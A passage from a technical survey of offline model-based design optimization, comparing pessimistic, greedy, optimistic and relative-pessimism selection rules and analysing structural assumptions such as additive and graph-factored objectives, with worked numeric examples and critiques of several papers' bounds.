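Bounding the difference between two designs directly gives a tighter bound than combining their separate bounds. The new design and the second recorded one both depend on the poorly measured second coefficient, so part of the uncertainty cancels. The width for their difference is β√(dᵀΛ⁻¹d), where d is the difference between their feature vectors. This is 0.20, compared with 1.02 for the two separate widths added together. The predicted difference is 0.23, so the new design is better than the second recorded one by at least 0.02. Against the first recorded design, the lower bound is −0.12. Since the laboratory doesn't know which recorded design is best, it would need a positive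 lower bound against both. More data can make both bounds positive in a linear or additive model, but not in the Lipschitz case.

Benchmark results measure realized improvement. In a two-dimensional quadratic example from *Design-Bench* (2022), an offline method finds a design much better than any in the dataset. The paper attributes such gains to the objective's compositional structure. That structure explains how improvement is possible, but a high benchmark score doesn't establish that the guaranteed improvement on a new problem is positive.

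### Why the guarantee still has value with noisy data

With exact records, a guarantee of doing no worse than x_b adds nothing, because the laboratory could return x_b itself. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026), which studies the noiseless case, points out that the observed values identify the best tested design directly. Noisy values don't reliably identify it. In the three-design example, the design with the highest sample mean was the worst. A guarantee of finding a design nearly as good as the best recorded one is therefore useful when records are noisy. The theorem provides this guarantee when the best recorded design has a small width, but the greedy rule has no such guarantee.

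The advantage disappears when every design has the same small number of measurements. In *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?*, Zhang, Zhai and Zanette (2024) consider 10,000 options with one measurement each. Half are good, with measurements spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half are bad, with Gaussian measurements of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. For δ = 0.1, every width is about 2.5, so the pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest measurement. No good option can measure above 1.5, but at least one bad option does with probability above 99.8%. The rule therefore almost always picks an option whose true mean is 0, and the floor it guarantees is typically about −0.6.

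A random choice among the 10,000 options scores 0.5 on average. The laboratory can certify a lower bound of about 0.488 on this average, with probability at least 0.9, because measurement errors largely cancel across the options. Averaging the separate lower bounds could not produce this result, because their widths of 2.5 would not cancel. The bound applies only to the mean score, so a laboratory that makes a single random design still has a 50% chance of getting a bad one. A large random batch would have a mean score close to the overall average.

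Zhang and colleagues also look for random choices that do better than the uniform one. Searching over all probability distributions would widen the confidence bounds by a factor of about 100 (√10,000) and cancel the benefit. Their method, TRUST, therefore starts from a reference distribution based on the data, considers only distributions within a set distance of it, and estimates their improvement over it pessimistically. TRUST returns the reference if the distance limit is zero and matches the greedy rule if there is no limit.

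## Using structure to extend coverage to new designs

An additive model can guarantee that an unmeasured design is better than every recorded one. Suppose a design has two optional modifications. Design (1, 0) has the first, (0, 1) has the second and (1, 1) has both. A laboratory has measured (1, 0) and (0, 1) 100 times each, and each has a true value of 0.5. Assume f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, set the ridge parameter λ to 1 and, for illustration, set β to 1. Then Λ is 101 times the identity matrix. If the noise averages out, each estimated coefficient is 50/101, or 0.495.

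| Design | Measurements | Prediction | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.495 | 0.100 | 0.396 | 0.595 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 0.495 | 0.100 | 0.396 | 0.595 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.990 | 0.141 | 0.849 | 1.131 |

The lower bound for (1, 1) is 0.25 above the upper bound for either recorded design, so the improvement is certain under this model. It also holds with a provably valid multiplier, which the formula for linear models gives as β = 2.95 for noise of scale 0.5, a coefficient vector of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05. The separate bounds overlap at this β, but the direct bound on the difference still puts (1, 1) at least 0.20 above each recorded design.

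Now suppose the two modifications interfere with each other, and the true objective is

f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8x₁x₂.

The product x₁x₂ is zero in every record, so the data, the predictions and the widths are the same as before. But the true value of (1, 1) is now 0.2, so its lower bound of 0.849 is false, and the pessimistic rule picks the worst of the three designs. As with the double mutant earlier, more data of the same kind makes the bound worse, raising it to 0.986 with 10,000 measurements of each recorded design.

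If the laboratory knows from chemistry or physics only that the interaction is at most h in magnitude, rather than exactly zero, it can subtract h from the lower bound for (1, 1). With β = 1, the direct comparison still guarantees an improvement for any h below about 0.39.

### Splitting the objective into groups of variables

Kuba and colleagues extend this idea to objectives in which some variables interact and others don't. They call two variables xᵢ and xⱼ functionally independent, given all the others, if

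f(x) = g(x without xⱼ) + h(x without xᵢ)

for some functions g and h. Once the other variables are fixed, the best value of xᵢ then doesn't depend on xⱼ. If f is twice continuously differentiable, the condition is equivalent to ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 everywhere. The general definition replaces the single variables with sets of variables and holds a third set fixed.

Functional independence is a property of the objective, so variables can be functionally independent even when they are statistically dependent in the data. In one example, f(x) = −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)² and the records come from a correlated normal distribution. The data include values of x₁ near 1 and values of x₂ near 2, but not in the same design. A model that learns the two terms separately can still combine them to find the optimum, (1, 2).

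A functional graphical model is a graph with one node per variable, in which an edge may be missing only between functionally independent variables. A clique is a set of variables with an edge between every pair, and it is maximal if no further variable can join it. By their Theorem 1, f is a sum of functions, one for each maximal clique. For example, with seven variables and the maximal cliques {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, f is a sum of three functions of three variables each.

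The proof defines a probability distribution with density proportional to exp(f), which requires the integral of exp(f) to be finite. Two variables with no edge between them are conditionally independent under this distribution. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, the density is then a product of one function per clique, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

### What the data must cover

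With this structure, the data need to cover the settings of each group of variables (maximal clique) rather than whole designs. Lemma 2 in the paper shows that this requirement is never harder to meet, because for any comparator distribution, the largest density ratio for a group is at most the largest ratio for the whole design. The whole-design ratio is the group's ratio times a conditional ratio for the remaining variables, and that conditional ratio must be at least 1 somewhere because both conditional distributions sum to 1.

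Theorem 2 turns this into a regret bound. Let there be m groups, and let Fⱼ be the class of functions that the model allows for group j. The method fits the sum of the group functions by least squares and chooses the design x̃ with the highest prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stated bound is

f(x⋆) − f(x̃) ≤ c·√(1/(1 − ρ))·C·√(m·Σⱼ log(|Fⱼ|/δ)/N),

where c is an unspecified constant and C is the largest density ratio for any group under any candidate distribution. When candidates are single designs, C is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest group setting. The theorem makes four assumptions:

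- Every function in Fⱼ averages zero over the data distribution, which subtracting the averages achieves with negligible error.
- Under the data distribution, functions of different groups have a correlation of at most ρ.
- Each class Fⱼ contains the true function for its group.
- All the group functions take values between −1 and 1.

This theorem is about plain fitting and the greedy rule. Kuba and colleagues leave out pessimism to make the effect of structure easier to see. They add that a pessimistic version would need data covering only the group settings of the best design, instead of every setting a candidate might use. Pessimism without structure would still require the data to cover the best design as a whole.

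The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is correct for two groups, but the published proof doesn't establish it for three or more. Errors in different groups can cancel on the recorded designs and add up elsewhere, and the proof gives the cross terms between groups the wrong sign. For example, suppose three variables can each be −1, 0 or 1, and every record uses each value once, in random order. Functions of different variables then have a correlation of at most 1/2. But f(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) and its negative are both zero on every record, so no amount of data can distinguish them. At (1, 1, 1) they equal 1.5 and −1.5, although each variable equals 1 in a third of the records. Correcting the sign changes the factor for m groups to 1/(1 − (m − 1)ρ), which requires ρ to be below 1/(m − 1).

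When groups overlap, the bound can be infinite, because ρ is 1 if two groups share a variable and both classes contain the same function of it. Kuba and colleagues suggest applying the correlation condition to a smaller set of functions consistent with f. Another solution is the linear-model width, with one indicator feature for each setting of each group. Moving a function of the shared variable from one group to the other leaves every prediction unchanged, so the overlap doesn't affect this width.

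### An example with 30 variables

Suppose a design has 30 binary variables in 10 separate groups of three, and a laboratory has measured 1,000 designs chosen uniformly at random. There are about 1.07 billion possible designs, so the chance that the laboratory measured the best one is about one in a million. Each group has only eight settings, so its best setting should appear about 125 times in the data. The groups are independent under uniform sampling, so ρ is zero and the error in the proof doesn't matter here.

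We can also compute the coverage coefficient φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) for the whole design. The additive model has 71 free parameters, one for the baseline and seven for each group. Under uniform sampling, the coverage coefficient is 71 for every design, so the 1,000 records are about as informative about the best design as 1,000/71 ≈ 14 direct measurements of it.

Suppose each group adds 1 to the score in its best setting and 0 otherwise. The best possible design scores 10, while the best of the 1,000 records scores 5 or 6 in about 95% of datasets. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the 95% ellipsoid for 71 coefficients has a multiplier of about 9.6. If the best record scores 6 and the noise averages out, the direct comparison guarantees that the best design beats every recorded one by about 1.5. Kuba and colleagues' theorem has an unspecified constant, so we can't calculate such a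 margin from it, but it shows why the data required need not grow exponentially with the number of variables.

A laboratory that is unsure about the groups can assume less structure, at a cost:

| Assumed structure | Free coefficients | Equivalent measurements of any design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of 3 variables | 71 | 14 |
| 5 groups of 6 variables | 316 | 3.2 |
| 10 groups of 3, with interactions between every two groups | 2,276 | 0.44 |
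| None | 1.07 billion | 0.0000009 |

The third model has more coefficients than the laboratory has records, so the data can't determine all of them. The data can still reveal a strong interaction between a specific pair of groups, since each of the pair's 64 joint settings appears about 16 times. But they contain almost no information about what happens when many groups are at their best settings together. Suppose the score fell to zero whenever eight or more groups were at their best. There is a 99.8% chance that a dataset of 1,000 records would contain no such design. The additive model would then fit perfectly, and both the greedy and the pessimistic rules would choose a design that scores zero.

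### Learning the groups from data

When the groups are unknown, Kuba and colleagues estimate them using an identity for inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution:

E[xᵢxⱼf(x)] = E[∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ].

If two variables are functionally independent, the right-hand side is zero. The method therefore averages xᵢxⱼy over the N records and omits the edge if the average is within z/√N of zero, where z is a quantile of the standard Gaussian distribution. For a 5% test with 1,000 records, this threshold is 0.062.

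A zero average doesn't imply functional independence, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. For f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, the expected average is zero for every pair, although all three variables interact. The 5% test then omits each edge about half the time, however large the dataset, and a model that lacks any one of the three edges can't represent f. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that a zero average may not imply independence, but consider the method practical for finding a useful graph. For a lower bound, a missing edge is more harmful than an unnecessary one, because it can make the bound false rather than just wider. Small datasets make missing edges more likely, since the test omits an edge unless the data show an interaction.

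Most datasets are not Gaussian, so the method first uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that converts designs into approximately Gaussian variables and back. The groups then depend on which variables the network learns. For example, the function x₁² − x₂² has no interaction between x₁ and x₂, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into 2uv, a pure interaction between the new variables u and v.

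The paper's experiments use synthetic objectives that have the assumed structure. The simplest has binary variables arranged in a ring, with f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_d x₁ and uniformly sampled data. Over 50 runs, the regret of a structured model given the correct groups stayed near zero as the number of variables grew, while the regret from choosing the best recorded design increased sharply. The pairs overlap, so the result suggests that the method can work outside the theorem's conditions.

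In a harder test, the method had to discover overlapping groups of three variables in problems with 11, 21, 31 and 41 variables, after a random transformation had disguised the original variables. It found better designs than plain gradient ascent, a pessimistic neural-network method, and gradient ascent on the same learned variables without groups. The advantage grew with the number of variables. Results were similar in problems with 41 and 61 variables where the original inputs came from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. The evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. In benchmark results that Qian and colleagues report, the method beat plain gradient ascent on two robot-design tasks but not on a superconductor task or two DNA tasks.

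### Accuracy along the search path

Structure also matters for the condition that Qian and colleagues propose, accuracy along the search path, which they call algorithm-dependent learnability. With high probability, the surrogate must satisfy

(1 − ε)f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f(x)

at every design x that the algorithm evaluates when it runs on f̂. For algorithms that use gradients, the condition instead limits the error in the gradient to ζ at the visited points.

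They prove guarantees for three algorithms. The first two choose a set of items, such as sensor locations, and assume that f is submodular, meaning that items have diminishing returns. In the table, r = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), n is the number of available items, and τ is the local search's stopping tolerance.

| Search | Assumptions about f | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Add the best item k times | Diminishing returns; adding items never lowers f | At least a share a·(1 − rᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ) of the maximum, with a = (r/k)/(1 − r(1 − 1/k)) |
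| Add or remove single items | Diminishing returns; f is never negative | At least a share r/(3 + 2n((1 + τ/n²)/r − 1)) of the maximum |
| T steps of gradient descent | f is convex, with gradients of length at most G on a region of diameter D | Within (G + ζ)D/√T + ζD of the minimum |

The first theorem also covers functions with only approximately diminishing returns, with a smaller guaranteed share. Its proof shows how accuracy on the path combines with the structure of f. If Xᵢ is the set after i steps and X⋆ is the best set of size k, diminishing returns imply that some item in X⋆ closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The algorithm evaluates that item using f̂, so its actual choice can be worse only by a factor of r:

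f(Xᵢ₊₁) ≥ r·[(1 − 1/k)f(Xᵢ) + f(X⋆)/k].

Repeating this k times gives the share in the table. Errors accumulate over the steps, so the values must be very accurate. For 10 items, the guaranteed share is 65% with exact values, 59% with errors of 1% and 30% with errors of 10%. For 100 items, errors of 1% reduce it from 63% to 31%. Errors of 1% also reduce the local search's share from 33% to 14% with 100 available items and a negligible τ. For gradient descent, more steps reduce the first term but not the error ζD.

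Even if the model is accurate along the search path, the assumptions about f are still needed, because a search on an objective with several peaks can end at a low one. Diminishing returns and convexity rule this out. The records can contradict these properties but can't establish them for every design.

The accuracy condition can't be checked directly either, because it involves the true values of designs that nobody has measured. If the confidence width Γ is valid, the condition holds when L(x) is positive and Γ(x) ≤ ε·L(x) at every visited design, but then the width's validity has to be established. In the two-feature example, this check passes with ε = 0.26 at both recorded designs and at (1, 1), but with the hidden interaction, the actual error at (1, 1) is almost four times the true value. Qian and colleagues use their theory to motivate a method that learns from artificial search paths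 through the records, but they describe the connection as "motivational rather than a formal implication" and don't verify the conditions.

### Ranking near-optimal designs correctly

Choosing a design requires only the order of the predictions, not their exact values. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how often a surrogate ranks good designs above worse ones. It calls a design near-optimal if its score is within ε of the maximum. The ranking error is the probability that the surrogate's prediction for a random near-optimal design is no higher than its prediction for a random design that is not near-optimal.

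Their Theorem 5 bounds this error for a model trained on pairs of records. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ranking error ≤ training error + 2R + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) + Δ.

The training error is the share of recorded pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, and R measures how easily the model class can fit random labels. The last term, Δ, is the largest difference, for any model in the class, between error on the training pairs and error on the pairs that matter. For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the third term is 0.12, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. Adding records from the same distribution does not shrink Δ.

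For smooth versions of the ranking loss, Lyu and colleagues bound Δ by a constant times the distance between the training designs and the designs in the target pairs. Another of their results isolates the average distance from near-optimal designs to the nearest data. When they trained on only the worst 60% of designs for a two-dimensional function, the ranking error increased with distance from the data. But distance is a crude measure when the objective has known structure. In the 30-variable example, the nearest record typically differs from the best design in six or seven variables, yet the additive model has the equivalent of 14 measurements at the best design.

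The paper also argues that training on rankings is provably better than minimizing squared error. Its Theorem 7 bounds the ranking error of a regression model by

(8/γ²)·(training squared error + 2R′ + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2N))),

where R′ is the complexity of the squared-error class and γ is the smallest difference in score between a near-optimal design and any other. The argument is that a model can reverse two scores that differ by γ only if it is wrong about at least one of them by γ/2. For a continuous objective, however, designs just inside and just outside the near-optimal set can have almost equal scores. In that case γ is zero and the bound says nothing.

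The two theorems also make different assumptions about the data. The regression proof treats the training designs as an equal mixture of near-optimal designs and the rest, so it has no term like Δ, while the ranking bound allows the training data to differ from the target. Comparing the bounds therefore doesn't establish that ranking is better.

A small ranking error doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the error is averaged over pairs of designs. Suppose there are a million designs, 100 of them near-optimal, and the surrogate ranks every design correctly except a very poor one, which it puts first. Its ranking error is about one in a million, but the greedy rule chooses the poor design. This is the optimizer's curse again, and a regret guarantee would have to limit the error at the top of the ranking.

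A laboratory can compute the training error and estimate the complexity of the model class, but it can't compute Δ without knowing which designs are near-optimal. Lyu and colleagues' method uses the top 20% of the records in place of those designs. In the 30-variable example, those records would mostly score 2 or 3, compared with 10 for the best design. A ranking model also has no fixed scale, since doubling all its predictions leaves the order unchanged. The laboratory still needs a second model that predicts actual scores, with a valid confidence width, to obtain a certified floor for the design it selects.

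## When to maximize the lower bound and when to use another rule

The pessimistic rule has the highest certified lower bound, and its regret bound depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, but it isn't the best rule for every problem. In the three-design example, it selected a design that was 0.15 worse than B. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, by the usual worst-case standard, pessimism has no real advantage over the greedy rule or even the optimistic rule, which maximizes the upper bound.

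They consider a list of k designs, each measured at least once, with true scores between 0 and 1 and independent noise of scale 1. A rule in their family picks the design with the highest index

f̂(x) + α/√N(x),

where f̂(x) is the sample mean, N(x) is the number of measurements and α is a constant fixed in advance. Let β = √(2 log(k/δ)), so that the confidence width is Γ(x) = β/√N(x). Setting α = −β gives the pessimistic rule and α = 0 the greedy rule. Setting α = β gives the optimistic rule, which picks the design with the highest upper bound U(x) = f̂(x) + Γ(x). Online methods use optimism to explore.

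### Three rules with the same worst case

Suppose the measurement counts are fixed and n is the smallest of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has an expected regret of at least a constant times 1/√n on some problem with those counts. As in the earlier example with two pass-or-fail designs, it is impossible to tell reliably from the data whether the least-measured design is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. When m designs all have about n measurements, the 1/√n in this bound rises to √((log m)/n), because noise is then likely to make one of the poor designs look good.

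Every rule with α between −β and β matches this lower limit up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the sign of α. If each sample mean is within its width of the true score, then each index is within 2β/√n of the true score, since the adjustment adds at most another β/√n. Picking the highest index therefore gives regret of at most 4β/√n. With a suitable δ, the expected regret is at most 12√(log(k/δ)/n), including the cases where a sample mean falls outside its width.

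The result is of little use for design problems, because n is the number of measurements of the least-measured design. Regret can't exceed 1 here, and the upper bound falls below 1 only if every design has at least 267 measurements in a list of three designs, or about 2,100 in a list of a million. When some designs have one measurement or none, the worst case is bad for every rule, so a worst-case criterion can't distinguish between the rules.

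### Which datasets favor which rule

The rules differ on individual problems. Number the designs from best to worst, and let Δᵢ be the gap between the best score and the score of design i. The regret bounds in Xiao and colleagues then take this form, apart from an added δ:

| Rule | Bound on expected regret (smallest value over i) | Small when |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Δᵢ + 2Γᵢ | Some good design has many measurements |
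| Greedy | Δᵢ + Γᵢ + largest Γⱼ among worse designs | Some good design and all worse ones have many measurements |
| Optimistic | Δᵢ + 2 × largest Γⱼ among worse designs | All designs worse than some good one have many measurements |

The pessimistic row is the basic theorem, and the optimistic row follows from the mirror-image argument. If x_u has the highest upper bound, then f(x⋆) ≤ U(x⋆) ≤ U(x_u) ≤ f(x_u) + 2Γ(x_u), so the regret is at most twice the width of the chosen design. Either x_u is at least as good as design i, or it is one of the worse designs and its width is included in the maximum. For any given i, the greedy bound is the average of the other two, so it is never lower than both.

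The paper uses an example to show which condition is easier to meet. A random set of m designs has unlimited measurements, and the rest have one each. The pessimistic bound is then at most the gap of the best well-measured design, while the optimistic bound is at least the gap of the worst poorly measured one. Pessimism therefore has the smaller bound unless the well-measured designs are exactly the m worst. The chance of this is one in two for two designs with m = 1, but only one in 252 for ten designs with m = 5.

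This argument, Proposition 1 in the paper, compares upper bounds on the regrets rather than the regrets themselves, so the paper also reports simulations. They use 100 designs with true scores spaced 0.01 apart and Gaussian noise of variance 1, and average the regret over 500 runs. The pessimistic rule did best when 30% of the measurements were of either the best design or the tenth best and the rest were spread evenly. The optimistic rule did best when the best design received only 0.01% of the measurements. The rules ranked the same in a similar dataset with very few measurements of the ten best designs.

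Further simulations varied the number of designs. With two designs, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did better on about half of the problems. When a random half or quarter of the designs received 100 measurements each, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did better quickly approached 1 as the number of designs grew.

Real datasets aren't random subsets of the possible designs, and a laboratory may well have measured mostly poor ones. That still isn't enough for optimism to work, because its guarantee requires data that rule out nearly all the poor designs. Measuring designs one at a time can't achieve this for a protein with 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences. Without a model that connects designs, every unmeasured sequence has the same upper bound, so the optimistic rule picks among them arbitrarily, and most random sequences don't fluoresce.

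### Why the optimality claims differ

Jin and colleagues call pessimism "minimax optimal" and describe its choice as a "best effort" that no other policy can improve on. Xiao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to such claims, but the two papers measure optimality differently. Jin and colleagues' lower bound, given earlier, divides the regret by the uncertainty at the best design, which is about 1/√N(x⋆) if each design has its own indicator feature. The same regret therefore counts for less when the best design has few measurements than when it has many, whereas the plain worst-case criterion weights it equally in both cases.

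Xiao and colleagues also try evaluating rules on each problem separately. Among the rules whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible, they compare each rule's regret on a problem with the lowest regret that any of these rules achieves there. No rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem. A rule biased toward one design does unusually well when that design is best, and no single rule can match both this rule and one with the opposite bias.

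For example, suppose two designs have true scores of 1 and 0 and 100 measurements each. The greedy rule picks the worse design with probability 8 × 10⁻¹³. Adding 0.1 to the first design's sample mean reduces this to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the greedy rule's regret is about 200 times as large as the biased rule's. The ratio grows without limit as measurements accumulate, but both regrets shrink toward zero. The theorem therefore rules out one standard of optimality without showing that a laboratory would lose anything noticeable by using a fixed rule.

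The paper's last criterion does favor pessimism. It divides the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best design's score when you already know which design is best. If this difficulty is the standard error of the sample mean, 1/√N(x⋆), the pessimistic bound with δ = 1/N gives a ratio of at most order √(log N), where N is the total number of measurements. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. For example, if the best design has a million measurements and a much worse one has only one, the optimistic rule usually picks the worse design, and the resulting regret is hundreds of times the standard error for the best design.

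| How the criterion treats regret | Rules that do well | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst regret for fixed measurement counts | Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic | Xiao and colleagues |
| Regret divided by the lowest achievable on that problem | None | Xiao and colleagues |
| Regret divided by the uncertainty at the best design | Pessimistic | Jin and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues |
| Worst regret when 1/μ(x⋆) is at most C, for C ≥ 2 | Pessimistic | Rashidinejad and colleagues |

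These results are compatible. Pessimism is nearly optimal if we want small regret whenever the data are informative about the best design and accept large regret otherwise. That preference is reasonable, since no rule can reliably find the best design when the data contain no information about it, but it is an assumption about what matters, not a statistical result. The claim that no other policy can do better is true only in this sense, and another rule may well choose a better design on a particular dataset.

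### When the most-measured design is the better choice

Pessimism is not always optimal, even within a fixed coverage class. The exception, described earlier, is when the coverage coefficient C is between 1 and 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that choosing the most-measured design then gives a regret that shrinks exponentially with N, faster than the pessimistic rule's 1/√N bound.

Increasing the confidence multiplier moves the pessimistic rule toward choosing the most-measured design, because a very large penalty makes the measurement count outweigh the sample mean. Their Theorem 3 shows that no single setting of the multiplier works in both ranges of C. An exponentially small regret at C = 1.5 requires a multiplier that grows as a power of N, but the same multiplier gives a regret well above 1/√N on some problem with C = 6, where the most-measured design may be a poor one. A laboratory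 would therefore have to know which range it is in, and it can't determine from the counts alone whether its most-measured design is the best.

The exception applies only when there is a single decision. The same paper proves that when the choice can vary with an observed context, and there are at least two contexts, the lower-confidence-bound rule achieves the best possible rate for every C, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary design optimization has no context, so the exception applies to it. But the exception has little practical use there, because a laboratory that has taken most of its measurements on one design is usually looking for a better one.

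### Minimizing the worst-case regret

The pessimistic rule maximizes the worst-case score. Another cautious rule minimizes the worst-case regret, and Jiang and Xie point out that the two can lead to different designs. Regret is the best possible score minus the design's score. If f is known, the best possible score is a constant, so maximizing score and minimizing regret give the same result. While f is unknown, the best possible score varies across the plausible objectives, so the design with the highest worst-case score may not have the lowest worst-case regret.

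Suppose one design is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.9. The pessimistic rule picks the first. But either choice has a worst-case regret of 0.4, which is 0.9 − 0.5 for the first and 0.6 − 0.2 for the second. Choosing between them with a fair coin halves the worst-case expected regret to 0.2, because only one of the two designs can be the wrong choice. Jiang and Xie illustrate the same effect with a pair of options. Mixing can't raise the worst-case expected value above the first design's 0.5, because a mixture's worst case is a weighted average of the two lower bounds.

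The rules can also pick different single designs. If the laboratory in the three-design example has ruled out C for other reasons, and the maximum score is 1, the earlier bounds put A between 0.533 and 0.687 and B between 0.411 and 1. Maximizing the lower bound picks A, whose regret could be as high as 0.467. The regret rule picks B, whose regret could be at most 0.276, and B is in fact the better design. Picking B with probability 0.63 and A otherwise reduces the worst-case expected regret to 0.17, although the regret could still reach 0.467 if A is drawn.

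This advantage largely disappears when the list is long. If each design has its own interval and nothing else links their scores, the worst-case regret of x is the highest upper bound among the other designs minus L(x). If at least two designs could have the maximum score of 1, as unmeasured designs usually could, then whichever design the laboratory picks, another might score 1. The worst-case regret is therefore 1 − L(x), and minimizing it means maximizing L(x). Mixing hardly helps either, because with M such designs it reduces the worst-case regret by a fraction of at most 1/M. This limit holds because any mixture gives at least one of them a probability of 1/M or less.

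For a large design space without a model, then, minimizing worst-case regret leads to the pessimistic rule. The difference between the two rules matters when the list of designs is short or when the model strongly links the scores of different designs. Jiang and Xie recommend judging an algorithm by the performance measure it was built for, and cite Bhardwaj and coauthors' discussion of Xiao and colleagues' work as an example.

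### Maximizing the guaranteed gain over a reference

A laboratory with an established design may mainly want to avoid replacing it with a worse one. Relative pessimism, the approach used in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic*, addresses this by maximizing a lower bound on the gain over a reference design x_r. A short proof shows when this prevents a worse choice.

Let V be the set of functions in the model class that fit the data well enough, and define

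D(x) = min over g in V of [g(x) − g(x_r)].

The rule picks the design x_D with the highest D. If the class contains f and the fit threshold is loose enough to keep f in V, then

f(x_D) − f(x_r) ≥ D(x_D) ≥ D(x_r) = 0.

The first inequality holds because f is one of the functions in the minimum, and the second because x_D maximizes D. The last step holds because g(x_r) − g(x_r) is zero for every g. The rule is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference, however large V is, but only if V contains f.

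Ordinary pessimism lacks this protection when the reference has few measurements. With B as the reference in the three-design example, ordinary pessimism switches to A and loses 0.15, while relative pessimism stays with B. If every design has a separate interval, D(x) is L(x) − U(x_r) for any design x other than the reference, so relative pessimism leaves the reference only when another design's lower bound exceeds the reference's upper bound.

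The price is that the regret bound now depends on the reference too. By the same argument, the regret against a comparator x_c is at most

max over g in V of {[f(x_c) − f(x_r)] − [g(x_c) − g(x_r)]},

which can be as large as 2Γ(x_c) + 2Γ(x_r). Jiang and Xie report that Bhardwaj and coauthors need the data to cover the reference for this reason. Taking the data distribution as the reference meets that condition automatically, with a coverage coefficient of 1. It also weakens the guarantee, which then promises only a design no worse than the average of the distribution that produced the records. A named, well-measured design is usually a more useful reference.

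### Why a difference can be easier to bound

In a linear model, the width for the difference between two designs is β√(dᵀΛ⁻¹d), as before, with d = φ(x) − φ(x_r). Expanding the square shows why this can be smaller than the width for either score:

dᵀΛ⁻¹d = s(x)² + s(x_r)² − 2φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x_r), where s(x)² = φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x).

The last term removes uncertainty that the two designs share. By the triangle inequality, the width for the difference is at most the sum of the two separate widths, and it is much smaller when the designs share a poorly known feature.

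For example, suppose a laboratory has measured an old protein 200 times without a certain substitution and 200 times with it, but a new protein only 4 times, and that the substitution adds the same amount to either protein. The true contributions are 0.4 for the old protein, 0.5 for the new one and 0.2 for the substitution. The noise has scale 0.1, the coefficient vector has length at most 1 and δ is 0.05, so β = 1.43. The example also assumes that the noise averages out. The last column uses the new protein as the reference.

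| Design | Measurements | True value | Prediction | Width | Lower bound | Lower bound on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.65 |
| Old with substitution | 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| New (reference) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0 |
| New with substitution | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Separate widths for the two versions of the new protein would leave an uncertainty of 1.29 in their comparison. The direct width is only 0.14 because the poorly known contribution of the new protein cancels. The relative rule therefore adds the substitution to the new protein and guarantees a gain of 0.06. The pessimistic rule picks the old protein with the substitution, which has the highest lower bound but is 0.10 worse in this case.

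If the new protein contributed 0.1 instead of 0.5, the relative rule would still add the substitution to it, producing a design worth 0.3. That is better than the reference, as guaranteed, but only half as good as the pessimistic choice. The reference therefore has to be a design the laboratory would otherwise use. The calculation also depends on the substitution having the same effect in both proteins, which the laboratory can't test with these records.

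### Choosing a rule in practice

The choice of rule depends mostly on how much harm a bad design would do. If the chosen design goes straight into use and a failure would be expensive, as with a chip layout sent for manufacture, the pessimistic rule fits because it maximizes the certified lower bound. If the main risk is in replacing an existing design, relative pessimism fits better. The greedy rule is reasonable when the confidence widths are nearly equal, or when errors do little harm and the laboratory trusts its model throughout the search space.

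Many laboratories test a proposal before using it and can return to their existing design if the test fails. A bad result then wastes only the test, which makes uncertain designs more attractive. Suppose the existing design scores 0.60. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If these predictions are Gaussian and accurate, and the laboratory keeps the better of the old and new designs, the expected gain is 0.022 from the first candidate, which the pessimistic rule would pick, and 0.057 from the second.

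Uncertain designs are more worth testing when more tests may follow, because the results can guide later choices. A sensible plan is to test designs with high upper bounds in the early rounds, then use the lower bound to make the final choice, when no tests remain.

Testing a batch changes the decision in a similar way if the laboratory keeps only the best design. Testing both A and B accurately enough to tell them apart removes the regret between them. Variety also matters, because ten designs that each have an independent 20% chance of success give an 89% chance of at least one success, while ten close variants that all succeed or fail together give only 20%. The ten highest lower bounds may well belong to close variants of one recorded design, so the laboratory could reserve one place for the pessimistic choice and fill the others with different, more uncertain candidates. If it will use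 every design in the batch, the average score matters and this argument for risk no longer applies.

The choice of rule also depends on how the laboratory chose the designs it measured. Data gathered around good designs suit the pessimistic rule, which needs only one good design with a small width. If an expert made most of the measurements on a single design known to be the best, it is hard to do better than returning that design. If the records contain only poor designs and no model connects them to better ones, the pessimistic rule returns a poor design and the optimistic rule's choice is a guess. Changing the rule won't help much then, and the laboratory needs either new measurements or a structural assumption it can justify.

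## What neural-network methods keep of the guarantee

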